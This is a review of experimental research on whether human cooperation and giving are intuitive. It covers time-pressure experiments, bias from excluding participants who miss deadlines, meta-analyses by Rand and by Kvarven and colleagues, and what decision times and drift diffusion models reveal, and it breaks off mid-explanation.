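Excluding participants who don't comply with the time limits means the groups are no longer comparable, despite random assignment. People who decide slowly drop out of the time-pressure group but stay in the time-delay group.

An example with invented numbers shows how large the resulting gap can be. Suppose that 34 per cent of people decide quickly and give 60 per cent of their money, while the rest need more than 10 seconds and give 45 per cent. Suppose also that neither instruction changes what anybody gives, and that quick people wait when they have to. The average contributions are then:

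| Participants in the analysis | Time pressure | Time delay | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick people | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Slow people | 45 | 45 | 0 |
| Everyone | 50.1 | 50.1 | 0 |
| Only people who obeyed the time limit | 60 | 50.1 | 9.9 |

Time pressure changed nobody's choice in this example, yet the difference between compliant participants in the two groups is almost the same as in the replication. If 7.5 per cent of the delay group also answer too soon, and all of them are quick people, excluding them removes some of the most generous members of that group. The delay group's average then falls to 49.3, and the difference grows to 10.7.

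The example depends on quick deciders being more generous, a pattern that Rand, Greene and Nowak themselves had reported in 2012 for people without a time limit. The data from Grenoble, one of the 21 laboratories, look much like the example. The 107 people under time pressure gave 64.3 per cent on average, and the 114 under delay gave 64.6 per cent. The 25 people under pressure who answered in time gave 86.5 per cent, so the other 82 averaged about 57.5 per cent. Comparing only those 25 with the delay group increases the difference from almost zero to about 22 percentage points.

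An intention-to-treat analysis avoids this bias, but it measures the effect of telling people to hurry. If many people ignore the instruction, the estimate will be smaller than the effect of actually hurrying.

### Whether missed deadlines hid a real effect

Rand replied that the registered replication had reproduced the published finding, since analysing only compliant participants gave a similar result in both studies. He considers the data ambiguous about causation. If the instruction affected only the 34.1 per cent who obeyed it, the intention-to-treat difference would be 34.1 per cent of the true effect. Dividing the upper end of the interval, 1.86, by 0.341 gives 5.45, so the data are compatible with a true effect of up to about 5 points.

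Dividing the lower end of the interval in the same way gives −7.6, so the data also allow a sizeable effect in the opposite direction. Dilution cannot account for the whole compliant-only difference, because a true effect of 10.37 points among a third of participants would have raised the average of everyone under pressure by about 3.5 points, which is outside the interval. Even the lower end of the compliant-only interval, 6.2 points, is higher than the 5.45 points obtained by dividing the upper end. Under Rand's assumption about who responded to the instruction, some of the difference must therefore come from selection.

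The assumption also favors the hypothesis, because many people who missed the deadline did hurry. Except in a laboratory in Allahabad, where people under pressure took 41 seconds on average, each laboratory's average decision time was between 11.5 and 15.3 seconds under pressure and between 22 and 34 seconds under delay. Someone who answers in 12 seconds has missed the deadline but has probably had less time to deliberate than someone who answers in 27. If time pressure partly influenced such people, the true effect is probably smaller than Rand's upper limit.

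The whole 10.37 points could still be a real effect if time pressure made people who missed the deadline less generous. They would have had to give about 6 points less than they otherwise would, to cancel out the gain among those who answered in time. Bouwmeester and colleagues had thought this unlikely. People who missed the deadline would have had to deliberate more than people told to think carefully, and nobody had shown that they did.

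Rand suggests that the timers may be responsible. Participants could still answer after the countdown reached zero, so those who were late might have thought their choice no longer counted, wondered what was going on, or become annoyed with the experimenter. Rand acknowledges proposing this explanation after seeing the results. For many participants, the software recorded only the final submission time, so the data cannot show whether they changed their choice after time ran out.

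Rand also checked directly for selection. Those who obeyed the limit were slightly more likely to be men and had spent less time reading the instructions. But men gave somewhat less than women, and reading time was unrelated to giving, so neither difference would have inflated the effect. After controlling for every trait in the questionnaire, the difference among people who obeyed was 11.8 points. This test can detect only selection on traits that the laboratories measured. A strong inclination to give may make people decide quickly, and a questionnaire about age or individualism would not reveal that.

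Rand's other test compares laboratories. Suppose that time pressure has a real effect, but only on the third of people under pressure who obey the time limit. A laboratory with a difference of 1 point among all participants should then have a difference of 3 among those who obeyed, and one with a difference of 3 should have 9. Dropping the people who disobeyed would add 2 points in the first laboratory and 6 in the second. Across the 21 laboratories, Rand found a correlation of 0.36 between the difference among all participants and the amount that dropping people added, which was borderline statistically significant.

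For comparison, Rand removed ungenerous people from the pressure group and generous people from the delay group. The correlation was then −0.56, which Rand takes as evidence that excluding slow people does not in effect exclude selfish ones. But the critics claim only that slow people are somewhat less generous on average. Removing people at random gave a correlation of zero, so a loose link between speed and generosity would probably give a value between zero and −0.56. The positive correlation is some evidence of a real effect, though not strong evidence.

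Meeting a 10-second limit also does not guarantee that a person relied on intuition, because participants read the instructions before the clock started and could begin to deliberate then. Goeschl and Lohse (2018), in *Cooperation in public good games. Calculated or confused?*, note that Myrseth and Wollbrant reanalysed the 2012 data and found no effect among very fast decisions, where people most plausibly relied on intuition. But that reanalysis also selects people by speed and so could be biased, which is why a convincing test needs almost everyone to meet the limit.

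### Designs that nearly everyone obeyed

Everett and colleagues achieved this by teaching people the game beforehand. They recruited Americans on Mechanical Turk and preregistered the experiment, publishing their hypotheses and planned analysis in advance. Before playing a prisoner's dilemma, participants had to fill in the outcomes of an example game correctly. The time-pressure group then had 15 seconds to choose, the delay group had to wait 15 seconds before choosing, and a third group received no instruction about time.

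After the main decision, people in the delay group played another round under time pressure. Everett and colleagues excluded those who were too slow in that round, so the exclusions removed slow people from both groups. Only nine people in each group were too slow, and 1,140 remained in the analysis. The median decision time was about 9 seconds under pressure and 23 seconds under delay.

Cooperation was 63 per cent under time pressure, 57 per cent with no instruction and 49 per cent under delay. The 14-point gap between pressure and delay was highly significant. The design leaves little room for selection bias, so the result is much better evidence for intuitive cooperation than the 2012 studies.

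Everett and colleagues also told participants that they belonged to one of two competing teams and that their partner was either a teammate or a rival. People cooperated with 60 per cent of teammates and 53 per cent of rivals, and the gap was about the same however quickly they decided. Hurried people thus treated teammates and rivals differently, unlike the dual-process cooperator in Bear and Rand's model. Time pressure still raised cooperation with both.

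Isler and colleagues returned to the public goods game with 935 people in the United Kingdom, giving each player 40 pence. They thought some people had missed deadlines in earlier experiments because the slider was new to them, so they let everyone practise with it before reading about the game. They also told participants that they would earn nothing from the game if they answered outside the time limit. Of the people under time pressure, 90.0 per cent obeyed the limit, compared with 92.7 per cent of those under delay. Average decision times were 6.9 and 32.9 seconds respectively.

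Participants received one of three sets of instructions. The short version closely followed study 6. The long version added the formulas and worked calculations that experimental economists often use, which Isler and colleagues thought might put everyone in a reflective mood. The third version added an on-screen calculator that let people try out contributions and see the earnings. The table includes everyone, whether or not they obeyed:

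| Instructions | People who later identified both the selfish and the group-best choice | Pressure minus delay, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 43.3% | 7.44 | −0.22 to 15.10 |
| Long | 31.8% | −0.49 | −7.93 to 6.95 |
| With calculator | 51.4% | 4.75 | −2.81 to 12.32 |

With the short instructions, excluding the people who disobeyed changed the difference only from 7.44 to 7.12 points, so Isler and colleagues avoided the dispute over exclusions. They regard the result as the first independent evidence from time pressure that people cooperate intuitively in a social dilemma.

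That evidence is only suggestive. The interval for the short instructions just includes zero, although a rank-based test of contributions was significant (p = 0.025). Combining the short and calculator versions, the two in which Isler and colleagues expected an effect, gives a difference of 6.09 points, with an interval from 0.70 to 11.48. Averaging over all three versions gives about 3.9 points, with a margin of error slightly larger than the estimate.

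An average of that size would also fit within the limit Rand derived from the registered replication. The two large public goods experiments are therefore compatible with each other if time pressure raises contributions by a few points or not at all, but they do not support a difference of 10 to 15 points.

### Misunderstanding the game

People may also contribute because they do not realise that keeping the money would earn them more. In the registered replication, 35.9 per cent of participants could not identify both the choice that was best for themselves and the one that was best for the group. Understanding was lower still in Verkoeijen and Bouwmeester's first experiment, where, after playing, only 10 per cent of participants could correctly calculate a player's earnings in an example and another third got part of the calculation right.

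Contributions to groups of computers are a further sign of confusion, since nobody benefits from them. When Verkoeijen and Bouwmeester's participants did not know what the others would give, they gave about 19 of their 40 cents if they had human partners and about 23 if they had computer partners. Much of the apparent cooperation in these games may therefore be error.

Misunderstanding could produce a false effect if hurried people make more mistakes. Suppose that people who understand the game give 40 per cent on average, while confused people choose roughly at random and average 50. If time pressure increases the share of confused people from 30 to 60 per cent, the average contribution rises from 43 to 46 per cent, although nobody has become more generous. Misunderstanding could also hide a real effect. People who mistakenly believe that giving pays best have no reason to give less after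 deliberating, so including them would dilute any effect on people who understand the game.

Researchers cannot solve this problem just by checking understanding before the decision. Everett and colleagues note that in a supplementary study to the 2012 paper, people who answered questions about the game before contributing gave less than those who answered them afterwards. The questions may have prompted them to deliberate. Asking afterwards without a time limit also has a drawback, because someone who contributed in a hurry can work out the game while answering.

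Isler and colleagues dealt with this by randomly assigning time limits on the questions too. Having to answer quickly did not significantly reduce understanding of the game under any of the three sets of instructions. For the short instructions, they also estimated the effect of time pressure separately for people who did and did not understand the game, using a regression that accounts for the minimum and maximum people could give. The effect was significant only among those who understood, as Strømland, Tjøtta and Torsvik had also found. But the two estimates, 29 and 12 points, differ by only about one standard error, so the data are too imprecise to show that the effect depends on understanding.

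Goeschl and Lohse measured confusion from participants' behavior rather than their answers to questions. Each participant played the public goods game with human partners and also with computers whose contributions were fixed in advance. Anyone who gave money to the computers counted as confused, and nearly half did. Some participants had no time limit, and others had to decide within seven seconds. Depending on their group, those who missed the limit paid a small penalty, paid a much larger one, or were excluded from the game and its payments.

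Time pressure did not make people more likely to give to computer partners, so it does not seem to cause confusion. With human partners, however, people under pressure were more likely to give nothing and gave slightly less on average. The reduction came from people who were not confused. Goeschl and Lohse conclude that deliberation, not intuition, drives cooperation, as the self-control account predicts.

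Among people who understand the game, Isler and colleagues found that time pressure raised contributions, while Goeschl and Lohse found that it lowered them, so misunderstanding does not explain why the results conflict. A plausible reason is that the teams used different comparison groups. Isler and colleagues compared hurried people with people told to think carefully for at least 10 seconds, while Goeschl and Lohse compared them with people who could take as long as they liked.

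Of these researchers, only Everett and colleagues included both comparisons in one experiment. The 6-point difference between hurried people and people without instructions was not statistically significant. Most of the effect lay between people without instructions and people who had to wait. Making people wait may lead them to deliberate and notice that they would earn more by defecting, as the social heuristics hypothesis implies. But an instruction to think carefully may also suggest to participants that the experimenter is not looking for the obvious, generous answer. A comparison of time pressure with time delay cannot distinguish between these explanations.

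## Meta-analyses of intuition and cooperation

Most of the time-pressure experiments were too small to detect an effect of a few percentage points. Researchers have therefore turned to meta-analysis, which averages the results of many experiments and gives more weight to the more precise ones. These meta-analyses also include experiments that limit deliberation by means other than a deadline.

### Limiting deliberation without a clock

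One method is memory load, in which participants do a second task while they decide, such as remembering a row of digits, or listening to letters and pressing a button whenever a letter matches the one two places earlier. The task occupies working memory, which deliberation needs. In a review of these methods, Capraro reports that people under load showed less self-control when choosing between cake and fruit salad. But the second task may also interfere with the decision in other ways, such as by distracting people from the payoffs. Load can also only reduce deliberation, so it has no counterpart to time delay.

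In depletion studies, participants do a tiring task before the game, such as naming the ink colour of words that spell a different colour. The method works only if using self-control leaves people with less of it for the next task, which psychologists dispute. Some meta-analyses that correct for publication bias (the tendency of journals to favour positive results) estimate an effect near zero. Defenders of the method reply that these analyses included studies that never checked whether the first task had weakened anyone's self-control. If depletion does not work, a null result in a cooperation game provides no evidence about the effect of intuition.

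According to Capraro's review, Capraro and Cococcioni found that depleted people cooperated less in a prisoner's dilemma, but only if they were new to the game. In two other experiments, hunger and lack of sleep did not change contributions to a public good.

In a recall experiment, participants write about a time when following their intuition turned out well or careful reasoning turned out badly. The comparison group writes about the reverse. Rand, Greene and Nowak found in 2012 that recalling successful intuition increased cooperation, but Camerer and colleagues did not find this effect in a replication with 2,100 people. The writing task mentions intuition or reasoning, so participants may guess which one the experimenter wants them to use.

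Experimenters can also tell people to rely on emotion or on reason when they choose. This instruction is easy to follow, but emotion is not the same as intuition, and telling people to rely on emotion may evoke sympathy or sound like a request to be kind.

Some researchers give the instructions in a foreign language, which people process less automatically than their own. Dutch participants contributed less to a public good when they read the instructions in English. But in a later prisoner's dilemma experiment, Dutch women cooperated more when the instructions were in English or French. Reading in a foreign language is tiring, which could reduce deliberation as well as intuition.

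Capraro found only one experiment on cooperation that used electrical brain stimulation, targeting a region at the front of the brain that neuroscientists link to planning and self-restraint. Stimulating the region increased contributions and inhibiting it reduced them, as the self-control account would predict. The players had unequal endowments and played several rounds. The main meta-analyses do not include this experiment.

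### Rand's 2016 analysis

Rand's first meta-analysis, *Cooperation, Fast and Slow*, covered 67 experiments with 17,647 participants. Rand separated pure cooperation, where defecting always earns more, from strategic cooperation, where cooperating can earn more because of how the partner may respond.

The trust game contains both pure and strategic cooperation. The first player decides how much money to send to the second, the experimenter multiplies it, and the second player decides how much to return. Returning money is pure cooperation in a one-shot game, because the second player would earn more by keeping it all. Sending money is strategic, because the first player profits if the second returns enough. Offers in the ultimatum game are also strategic, because one player proposes how to divide a sum and both get nothing if the other rejects the proposal.

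In Rand's meta-analysis, promoting intuition increased pure cooperation by 17.3 per cent in relative terms. *The intuitive cooperation hypothesis revisited* (Kvarven, Strømland and colleagues, 2020) gives its own estimate as a share of Rand's, which implies that Rand's difference was about 6.1 percentage points. A rise from 35 to 41 per cent would fit both figures.

That estimate excludes people who did not follow the instructions. Rand (2016) reported in *Human Cooperation*, a lecture at the London School of Economics, that the increase was 13.5 per cent, or about 4.2 points, when the analysis included everyone.

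For strategic cooperation, the increase was only 1.0 per cent (p = .76). This p-value implies a 95% interval of about −5 to 7 per cent, so an effect as large as the one for pure cooperation is unlikely. Evans and Rand (2018), in *Cooperation and decision time*, attribute the contrast to intuition being less sensitive to context than deliberation. People who deliberated cooperated much less in games where defection always pays than in games where cooperation might pay, and this difference was smaller among people who relied on intuition.

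This contrast is better evidence for the social heuristics hypothesis than the average effect alone. If promoting intuition simply made people more generous, it should have increased both kinds of cooperation. But only 16 of the 67 experiments concerned strategic cooperation, and they used different games from the other experiments, so something else about those games could explain the difference.

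Rand also tested for publication bias and found no evidence of it. Two of the tests checked whether small experiments report larger effects than big ones, as they would if small experiments with null results went unpublished. Another checked whether significant results cluster unusually close to the threshold for significance.

In *Social dilemma cooperation (unlike Dictator Game giving) is intuitive* (2017), Rand reanalysed 31 of the pure cooperation experiments, with 13,447 participants, to compare men and women. Promoting intuition increased cooperation by 8.2 points among participants who complied and by 5.9 points among all participants. Among those who complied, the effect was 9.0 points for women and 6.2 for men, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

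### The effect across 82 experiments

Kvarven and colleagues pooled 82 experiments with 29,315 participants. They included only one-shot public goods games and prisoner's dilemmas in which players chose simultaneously, for real money and without deception. They counted each of the 21 laboratories in the registered replication as one experiment.

People in the more intuitive conditions cooperated 2.19 percentage points more (p = 0.005), about half Rand's 2016 estimate for all participants. Kvarven and colleagues suggest that the new laboratory results may have reduced the effect of publication bias in the earlier literature, although Rand's tests had not detected any.

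The effects in individual experiments ranged from −9 to 32 points. About 62 per cent of the variation came from real differences between the experiments rather than chance. The true effects have an estimated standard deviation of 5.2 points, so the average effect of 2.19 points is a poor guide to the result of any one experiment.

To find out why the results varied so much, Kvarven and colleagues compared the manipulations. The table combines their estimates with figures from *Supplemental Online Material A*, which accompanies their paper:

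| Manipulation | Experiments | Participants who complied | Intuition minus deliberation, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time limits | 56 | 76% | 0.6 |
| Depletion | 7 | 99% | 0.4 |
| Memory load | 2 | 100% | 1.3 |
| Recalling successful intuition or reasoning | 7 | 81% | 1.8 |
| Instructions to rely on emotion or reason | 6 | 100% | 15.5 |
| Other instructions, including foreign languages | 4 | 100% | 3.2 |

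*The compliance rate for emotion instructions comes from five of the six experiments.*

Only the emotion instructions had a significantly larger effect than time limits. The two memory-load experiments had 286 participants in total, far too few to show whether load has an effect.

Without the six emotion experiments, the average difference fell to 1 point (p = 0.076). The share of variation due to real differences between experiments fell from 62 to 20 per cent, and the standard deviation of the true effects fell from 5.2 to 2.1 points. When Kvarven and colleagues also removed the time-limit experiments, the average difference for the remaining manipulations was 1.62 points, which was not significant either (p = 0.177).

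The preregistered studies alone gave a difference of 0.79 points, which was also not significant. These were the registered replication, the recall experiment by Camerer and co-workers, and the experiment by Everett and colleagues, in which time pressure increased cooperation.

Kvarven and colleagues kept people who had not complied because excluding them can make the groups no longer comparable. They tested this on data from Rand and co-workers' 2014 study. Participants in India were about 25 percentage points less likely to comply than Americans, and compliance fell by about 2 points with every ten years of age. Participants in India also cooperated less than Americans, and older people cooperated more.

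Excluding people who did not comply therefore changes who is in the sample, but the changes shift average cooperation in opposite directions, since losing participants in India raises it and losing older people lowers it. The reanalysis is good evidence that people who complied differ from those who did not, but it does not establish that excluding those who did not comply exaggerates the effect of intuition.

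### Whether emotion instructions are a fair test

Kvarven and colleagues suspect that the emotion instructions create a demand effect, in which participants do what they think the experimenter wants. Asking participants to use their heart may sound like encouragement to be nice, and asking them to use their brain may sound like advice to calculate their earnings. People told to decide within ten seconds may guess that the study is about speed, but they have less basis for guessing whether the researchers expect fast decisions to be generous or selfish.

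Another possibility is that emotion instructions are the only manipulation strong enough to change how people decide. All participants complied with them, whereas about a quarter of people given time limits did not comply. Kvarven and colleagues find this explanation less plausible, and note that the social heuristics hypothesis gave no reason in advance to expect emotion instructions to work when the other manipulations did not.

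The instructions in the recall experiments also say openly that the study concerns intuition and reasoning, yet the estimated effect is only 1.8 points. If the emotion instructions had a larger effect only because participants wanted to please the experimenter, participants would have to believe that emotion calls for generosity and that intuition does not. That is possible, because many people associate emotion with sympathy. But the emotion instructions could also have made people feel real sympathy, in which case the effect would be genuine but not an effect of intuition in general.

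The existing experiments cannot separate these explanations. A new experiment could do so by asking participants what they thought the researchers expected, or by telling some of them that the researchers expected selfish choices. Until someone does this, the emotion experiments are weak evidence about whether people cooperate by intuition, even though their effect is large and consistent.

### Which experiments to include

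Rand (2019) responded to an early version of this analysis in *Intuition, Deliberation, and Cooperation*, which pooled 91 experiments. People in the more intuitive conditions cooperated 3.1 points more, counting everyone whether or not they complied. Rand agreed that emotion instructions had a significantly larger effect than other manipulations and found no significant differences among the rest. Without the emotion experiments, the effect was 1.6 points and was still significant (p = .009).

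Rand's pool is larger partly because it includes games in which one player responds to another's choice, such as the trust game (second players) and the sequential prisoner's dilemma (second movers). It also includes two field experiments in which passers-by had more or less time to return a lost glove. According to Capraro, Rand argues that all of these meet the definition of pure cooperation. Kvarven and colleagues wanted choices that no earlier move had influenced. They excluded the glove experiments because no money was at stake and, Capraro adds, because the owner of the glove cannot return the favour.

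Kvarven and colleagues also repeated their analysis with the sequential games included. Across eight versions without the emotion experiments, the estimates ranged from 0.9 to 1.8 points, and every 95% interval included zero, though one ran from −0.01 to 2.11. They conclude that excluding sequential games does not explain why Rand's result was significant and theirs was not. Capraro's account suggests that these versions still left out the glove experiments, and this omission may explain part of the difference.

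The two results are closer than the argument over significance suggests. The p-values imply intervals of about −0.1 to 2.1 points for Kvarven and colleagues and 0.4 to 2.8 for Rand, so both are compatible with an effect of one or two points. On the same evidence, Rand reports support for the hypothesis and Kvarven and colleagues report none, mainly because only Rand's estimate passes the usual significance threshold.

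The two sides disagree on a factual question, which is what better experiments would find. Rand expects larger effects if more participants comply and understand the game. Kvarven and colleagues found no significant relationship between an experiment's compliance rate and its effect. Among time-limit experiments, raising compliance from 50 to 100 per cent was associated with an effect about half a point smaller, but the margin of error was more than four points, so the data do not rule out a sizeable benefit from better compliance. The evidence on understanding also conflicts. Evans and Rand cite a large study that found an effect only among people who understood the game, while the registered replication found none in that group.

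### How large an experiment would have to be

Kvarven and colleagues consider the possibility that the true effect is positive but tiny. The number of participants an experiment needs then becomes very large. For two equal groups, it is

*N* = 4 × 2.8² × σ²/δ²,

where δ is the true difference between the groups, σ is the standard deviation of cooperation within them, and 2.8 is the multiplier that gives an 80 per cent chance of a significant result. With σ = 40 points, as Kvarven and colleagues assume, an experiment needs about 500 people to detect a difference of 10 points. It needs 15,486 for a difference of 1.8 points and 50,176 for a difference of 1 point. Even the registered replication, with its 3,596 participants, could reliably detect only a difference of about 3.7 points.

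Small experiments also overestimate small effects when they detect them. With 1,000 participants, a difference has to be about 5 points to be statistically significant. If the true effect is 1 point, any significant positive result from an experiment of that size will be at least about five times that. Kvarven and colleagues therefore think most positive findings in this literature are probably major overestimates.

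A tiny average effect could hide large effects in opposite directions. Kvarven and colleagues acknowledge that comparing experiments would miss this if each one had a similar mix of people. Capraro describes an experiment by Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani in which time pressure made generous people more generous and competitive people more competitive, with no overall effect. In *Cooperation, Response Time, and Social Value Orientation*, Capraro, Guido and Szekely pooled eight experiments with 5,232 participants and found that the relationship between decision speed and cooperation depends on how much people care about others' earnings. Their data are decision times, which are weaker evidence about causes than random assignment to a time limit.

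The payoffs may also matter. Kessler, Kivimaki and Niederle found that time pressure increased cooperation when the benefit was less than twice the cost, and mostly reduced it when the benefit was more than four times the cost. Capraro notes that none of the existing frameworks explains this pattern. Such findings need replication, because researchers who compare many groups and payoffs will sometimes find a difference by chance.

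### Giving and other social decisions

In the dictator game, one player receives money and decides how much to give to another, who has no say. The gift creates no extra money, so two people who took turns giving would gain nothing. Rand therefore expects everyone to develop a habit of cooperating, but only people whose reputation depends on giving to develop a habit of giving. In Rand's 2017 account, women face stronger social norms of unselfishness than men do. An earlier pooled analysis by Rand and co-workers, covering 22 experiments and 4,366 participants, found that promoting intuition increased giving among women but not among men.

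Kvarven and colleagues point to a later meta-analysis by Fromell, Nosenzo and Owens that did not confirm this. It covered 22 papers with 60 experiments and 12,574 participants, who could give money to another person or a charity. Promoting intuition changed giving by −0.015 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.070 to 0.041. The estimates were negative in 57 per cent of experiments and positive in the rest, and most were not significant.

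The effect of promoting intuition on giving was close to zero for each type of manipulation. It was almost exactly zero for women and slightly negative for men. In the 32 experiments that the earlier analysis had not included, the estimates were slightly negative for both sexes. The earlier result for women was therefore probably due to chance.

Fromell, Nosenzo and Owens also ran a test that does not depend on whether people's first impulse is selfish or generous. If people have to restrain either impulse when they choose between their own interest and someone else's, such choices should tire them. Some dictators made 16 choices with this conflict and others made 16 without it, and all then did the task of naming ink colours. Those who had faced the conflict gave slightly fewer correct answers (146 against 149), but the difference was not significant. With 99 dictators in each group, the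 experiment could have missed a small effect.

Capraro's 2024 meta-analysis covers a wider range of decisions, adding truth-telling, rewarding or punishing others for what they have done, and deontology (following moral rules even when breaking them would do more good) to cooperation and altruism. An earlier version extended the social heuristics hypothesis to all one-shot games, and the 2024 version links the heuristics to an instinct for self-preservation. People intuitively avoid being harmed and avoid harming others, especially if they could be harmed themselves. They also dislike having less than someone else.

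These heuristics do not include a general impulse to cooperate or give. Someone who dislikes having less than others has a reason not to cooperate with a stranger, because a cooperator whose partner defects ends up with less than the partner. That person might still cooperate by intuition if experience has taught them to trust strangers. The self-preservation account therefore fits a small average effect on cooperation more easily than Bear and Rand's model, in which a population that mostly plays repeated games always cooperates by intuition. But Capraro developed the account to organise existing findings, many of which come from the same disputed manipulations. Experiments designed to test its predictions would be stronger evidence.

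## What decision times and changed answers reveal

Researchers can also let people decide at their own pace and record how long they take. Laboratory software does this automatically, so decision times are easy to collect, and many studies have used them to argue that one kind of choice is intuitive. But researchers don't randomly assign people to decide quickly or slowly, so fast deciders may differ from slow ones in other ways. In a newer method, each person gives a hurried answer and then a considered one, which shows directly which choices people revise.

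### Sorting choices by speed

Rubinstein's *Instinctive and Cognitive Reasoning* (2007) analysed the answers of several thousand students and lecture audience members to games on a website. They played for no money and were not told that the site recorded their decision times. Rubinstein sorted choices into instinctive ones, cognitive ones that require reasoning, and "reasonless" ones that people pick more or less at random.

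In one game, a player chose between an action that paid 2 or nothing and an action that paid 1 or nothing, depending on the opponent's move. The opponent lost whatever the player won. In equilibrium, players choose the action with the larger prize only a third of the time, because opponents guard against it. But 63 per cent of players chose it, and their median decision time was 37 seconds, compared with 50 seconds for those who chose the other action. Rubinstein interprets this as evidence that the larger prize attracts people immediately, while the other action requires them to think about the opponent.

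In the ultimatum game, members of lecture audiences who offered an equal split took a median of 43 seconds, and those who offered less took about a quarter longer. Those who accepted an offer of $10 out of $100 and those who rejected it both took a median of 27 seconds, so response times did not show which response was the impulsive one.

For most of the games, Rubinstein used decision times to infer which choices were instinctive, so the times cannot also confirm those labels. In *A Typology of Players*, Rubinstein (2016) applied the same idea more systematically to ten games, calling an action instinctive if people chose it faster than the median and contemplative if they chose it more slowly. Seventeen graduate students, asked which actions seemed more instinctive, mostly agreed with these labels in seven games and split about evenly in three. A person's share of contemplative choices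 in the other games only weakly predicted their choice in the remaining one, with correlations between 0.05 and 0.15 in eight of the ten games.

Evidence from decision times is contradictory on whether cooperation is intuitive. In 2012, Rand, Greene and Nowak found that people who decided faster gave more in a public goods game, and took this as a sign that cooperation is intuitive. Lohse, Goeschl and Diederich found the opposite pattern when more than 3,400 members of the general public decided online whether to contribute to a real public good. Contributors took 40 per cent longer on average than people who gave nothing, and the same individuals took longer when they contributed than when they did not. If fast choices are intuitive, this second result suggests that people are intuitively selfish.

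### Easy choices are fast

Krajbich, Bartling and colleagues (2015), in *Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference*, explain the contradiction without assuming two kinds of thinking. People take longer to choose between options they like almost equally. Most generous choices are therefore easy and fast in experiments that make generosity attractive, while most selfish choices are easy and fast in experiments that make generosity expensive.

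Suppose a person can pay $3 so that a stranger receives a larger sum, and values each dollar for the stranger at 25 cents. The person gives whenever the stranger would receive more than $12. Suppose also that every decision takes 10 seconds, minus 4 seconds for each dollar of difference in value between giving and keeping:

| Stranger would receive | Value of giving, after the $3 cost | Choice | Decision time |
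|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | −$1.50 | Keep | 4 seconds |
| $8 | −$1.00 | Keep | 6 seconds |
| $10 | −$0.50 | Keep | 8 seconds |
| $14 | $0.50 | Give | 8 seconds |
| $16 | $1.00 | Give | 6 seconds |
| $18 | $1.50 | Give | 4 seconds |

If an experimenter offers only sums from $6 to $14, keeping takes 6 seconds on average and giving takes 8, so the experimenter may conclude that this person is intuitively selfish. With only sums from $10 to $18, the average times reverse to 6 seconds for giving and 8 for keeping, even though the person follows the same rule in both experiments.

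Krajbich and colleagues found this pattern in a dictator game in which 25 people each made 70 choices between a more selfish and a more generous division of money. Selfish choices took a median of 2.8 seconds and generous ones 3.1. But the participants chose selfishly 64 per cent of the time, and the gap was larger among the more selfish ones. When the researchers estimated how strongly each person preferred one option to the other and compared choices of equal difficulty, the difference in speed disappeared.

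They then varied the payoffs in a four-player public goods game modelled on the 2012 one. Each of 175 students made three decisions. In the 2012 game, every unit contributed returned 0.5 units to each member of the group, and Krajbich and colleagues added versions with returns of 0.3 and 0.9:

| Return to each player per unit contributed | Average contribution | Faster half of participants | Slower half of participants |
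|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 25% | 14% | 38% |
| 0.5 | 47% | 43% | 53% |
| 0.9 | 63% | 70% | 58% |

All three games are social dilemmas, so if speed measured intuition, the social heuristics hypothesis would predict that fast deciders give more in each. But fast deciders gave less when giving was expensive and more when it was cheap. At the original return of 0.5, the difference was not statistically significant and was in the opposite direction to the 2012 result. This may be because participants in 2012 gave slightly more than half on average, while these students gave slightly less.

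Faster choices varied more with the payoffs (from 14 to 70 per cent) than slower ones (from 38 to 58 per cent). Intuition is supposed to be inflexible, so these fast choices look more like easy decisions than automatic ones.

*Fast but not intuitive, slow but not reflective* (Evans, Dillon and Rand, 2015) found in three studies that people who gave everything or nothing decided faster than people who gave an intermediate amount. People who felt torn between their own interest and the group's took longer, and making people feel more torn made them decide more slowly and choose more intermediate amounts. In two further studies, encouraging people to rely on intuition raised cooperation but changed neither how torn they felt nor how extreme their choices were. Rand had helped to introduce decision times as evidence that cooperation is intuitive. He now rejected that use of them, but maintained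 that experiments which promote intuition support the hypothesis.

Rubinstein's 2016 data do not fit this pattern. In a five-player contribution game, people who gave half took the least time, a median of 94 seconds, and people who gave everything took the most, 130 seconds. These players had no money at stake, so some may have picked the middle amount to avoid thinking. Even the claim that extreme choices are fast therefore seems to hold only in some settings.

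### Mistakes that look like generosity

Fast deciders may also make more mistakes. In the standard public goods game, selfish players do best by giving nothing, so any mistake they make looks like generosity. Recalde, Riedl and Vesterlund (2018), in *Error-Prone Inference from Response Time*, designed games in which a selfish player does best by giving an intermediate amount. Some other amounts leave both the player and the rest of the group worse off. Neither a selfish nor a generous person has a reason to choose those amounts, so the researchers counted them as mistakes.

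Experimenters placed the selfish optimum below the midpoint of the contribution range in some games and above it in others. Suppose that people can give from 0 to 10 and that everyone is selfish, but 40 per cent of fast deciders choose at random and give 5 on average. If the optimum is 3, fast deciders give 3.8 on average and slow ones give 3. If the optimum is 7, fast deciders give 6.2 and slow ones give 7. The same errors make fast deciders look generous in the first game and selfish in the second.

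Recalde and colleagues found that fast deciders gave more than slow ones when the optimum was low and less when it was high, and made more mistakes in both cases. This reversal also occurred when the experimenters imposed time pressure or delay, and in a simpler game in which giving everything was best for both the player and the group. Their 476 participants included many fast deciders whose choices barely responded to the payoffs.

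This last result conflicts with the public goods experiment of Krajbich and colleagues, in which fast choices responded strongly to differences in returns. The designs may explain the conflict. Krajbich and colleagues excluded 29 people who misunderstood the game, and their participants saw all three returns, which made the differences easier to notice. Recalde and colleagues showed each person only one payoff structure and acknowledge that their main games were harder to understand than the standard one. Time pressure did not noticeably increase confusion in the simpler games of Isler and colleagues or of Goeschl and Lohse, so mistakes probably explain less of the link between speed and giving in those games.

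### Separating a starting bias from the evidence

Average decision times mix several influences. The drift diffusion model separates them by using the whole distribution of decision times together with the choices. In the model, a person accumulates noisy evidence for and against cooperating until the total, *x*, reaches one of two boundaries. At *x* = *a* the person cooperates, and at *x* = 0 the person defects. In each short interval d*t*, the total changes by

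d*x* = *v* d*t* + noise.

The drift *v* is the average rate at which evidence accumulates, and is positive if the evidence favours cooperation. The person starts at *x* = *za*, where *a* is the distance between the boundaries and *z* is the starting bias. At *z* = 0.5 the start is halfway between the boundaries, and above 0.5 it is closer to cooperation. A more cautious person has a larger *a* and needs more evidence. A fourth quantity covers the time spent reading the screen and pressing the button.

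A starting bias and a drift can produce the same amount of cooperation but different decision times. Without drift, the chance of cooperating equals *z*. Without bias, it is 1/(1 + e^(−*av*)). With *a* = 5, a drift of 0.2 and a starting bias of 0.73 each lead to cooperation in 73 per cent of decisions:

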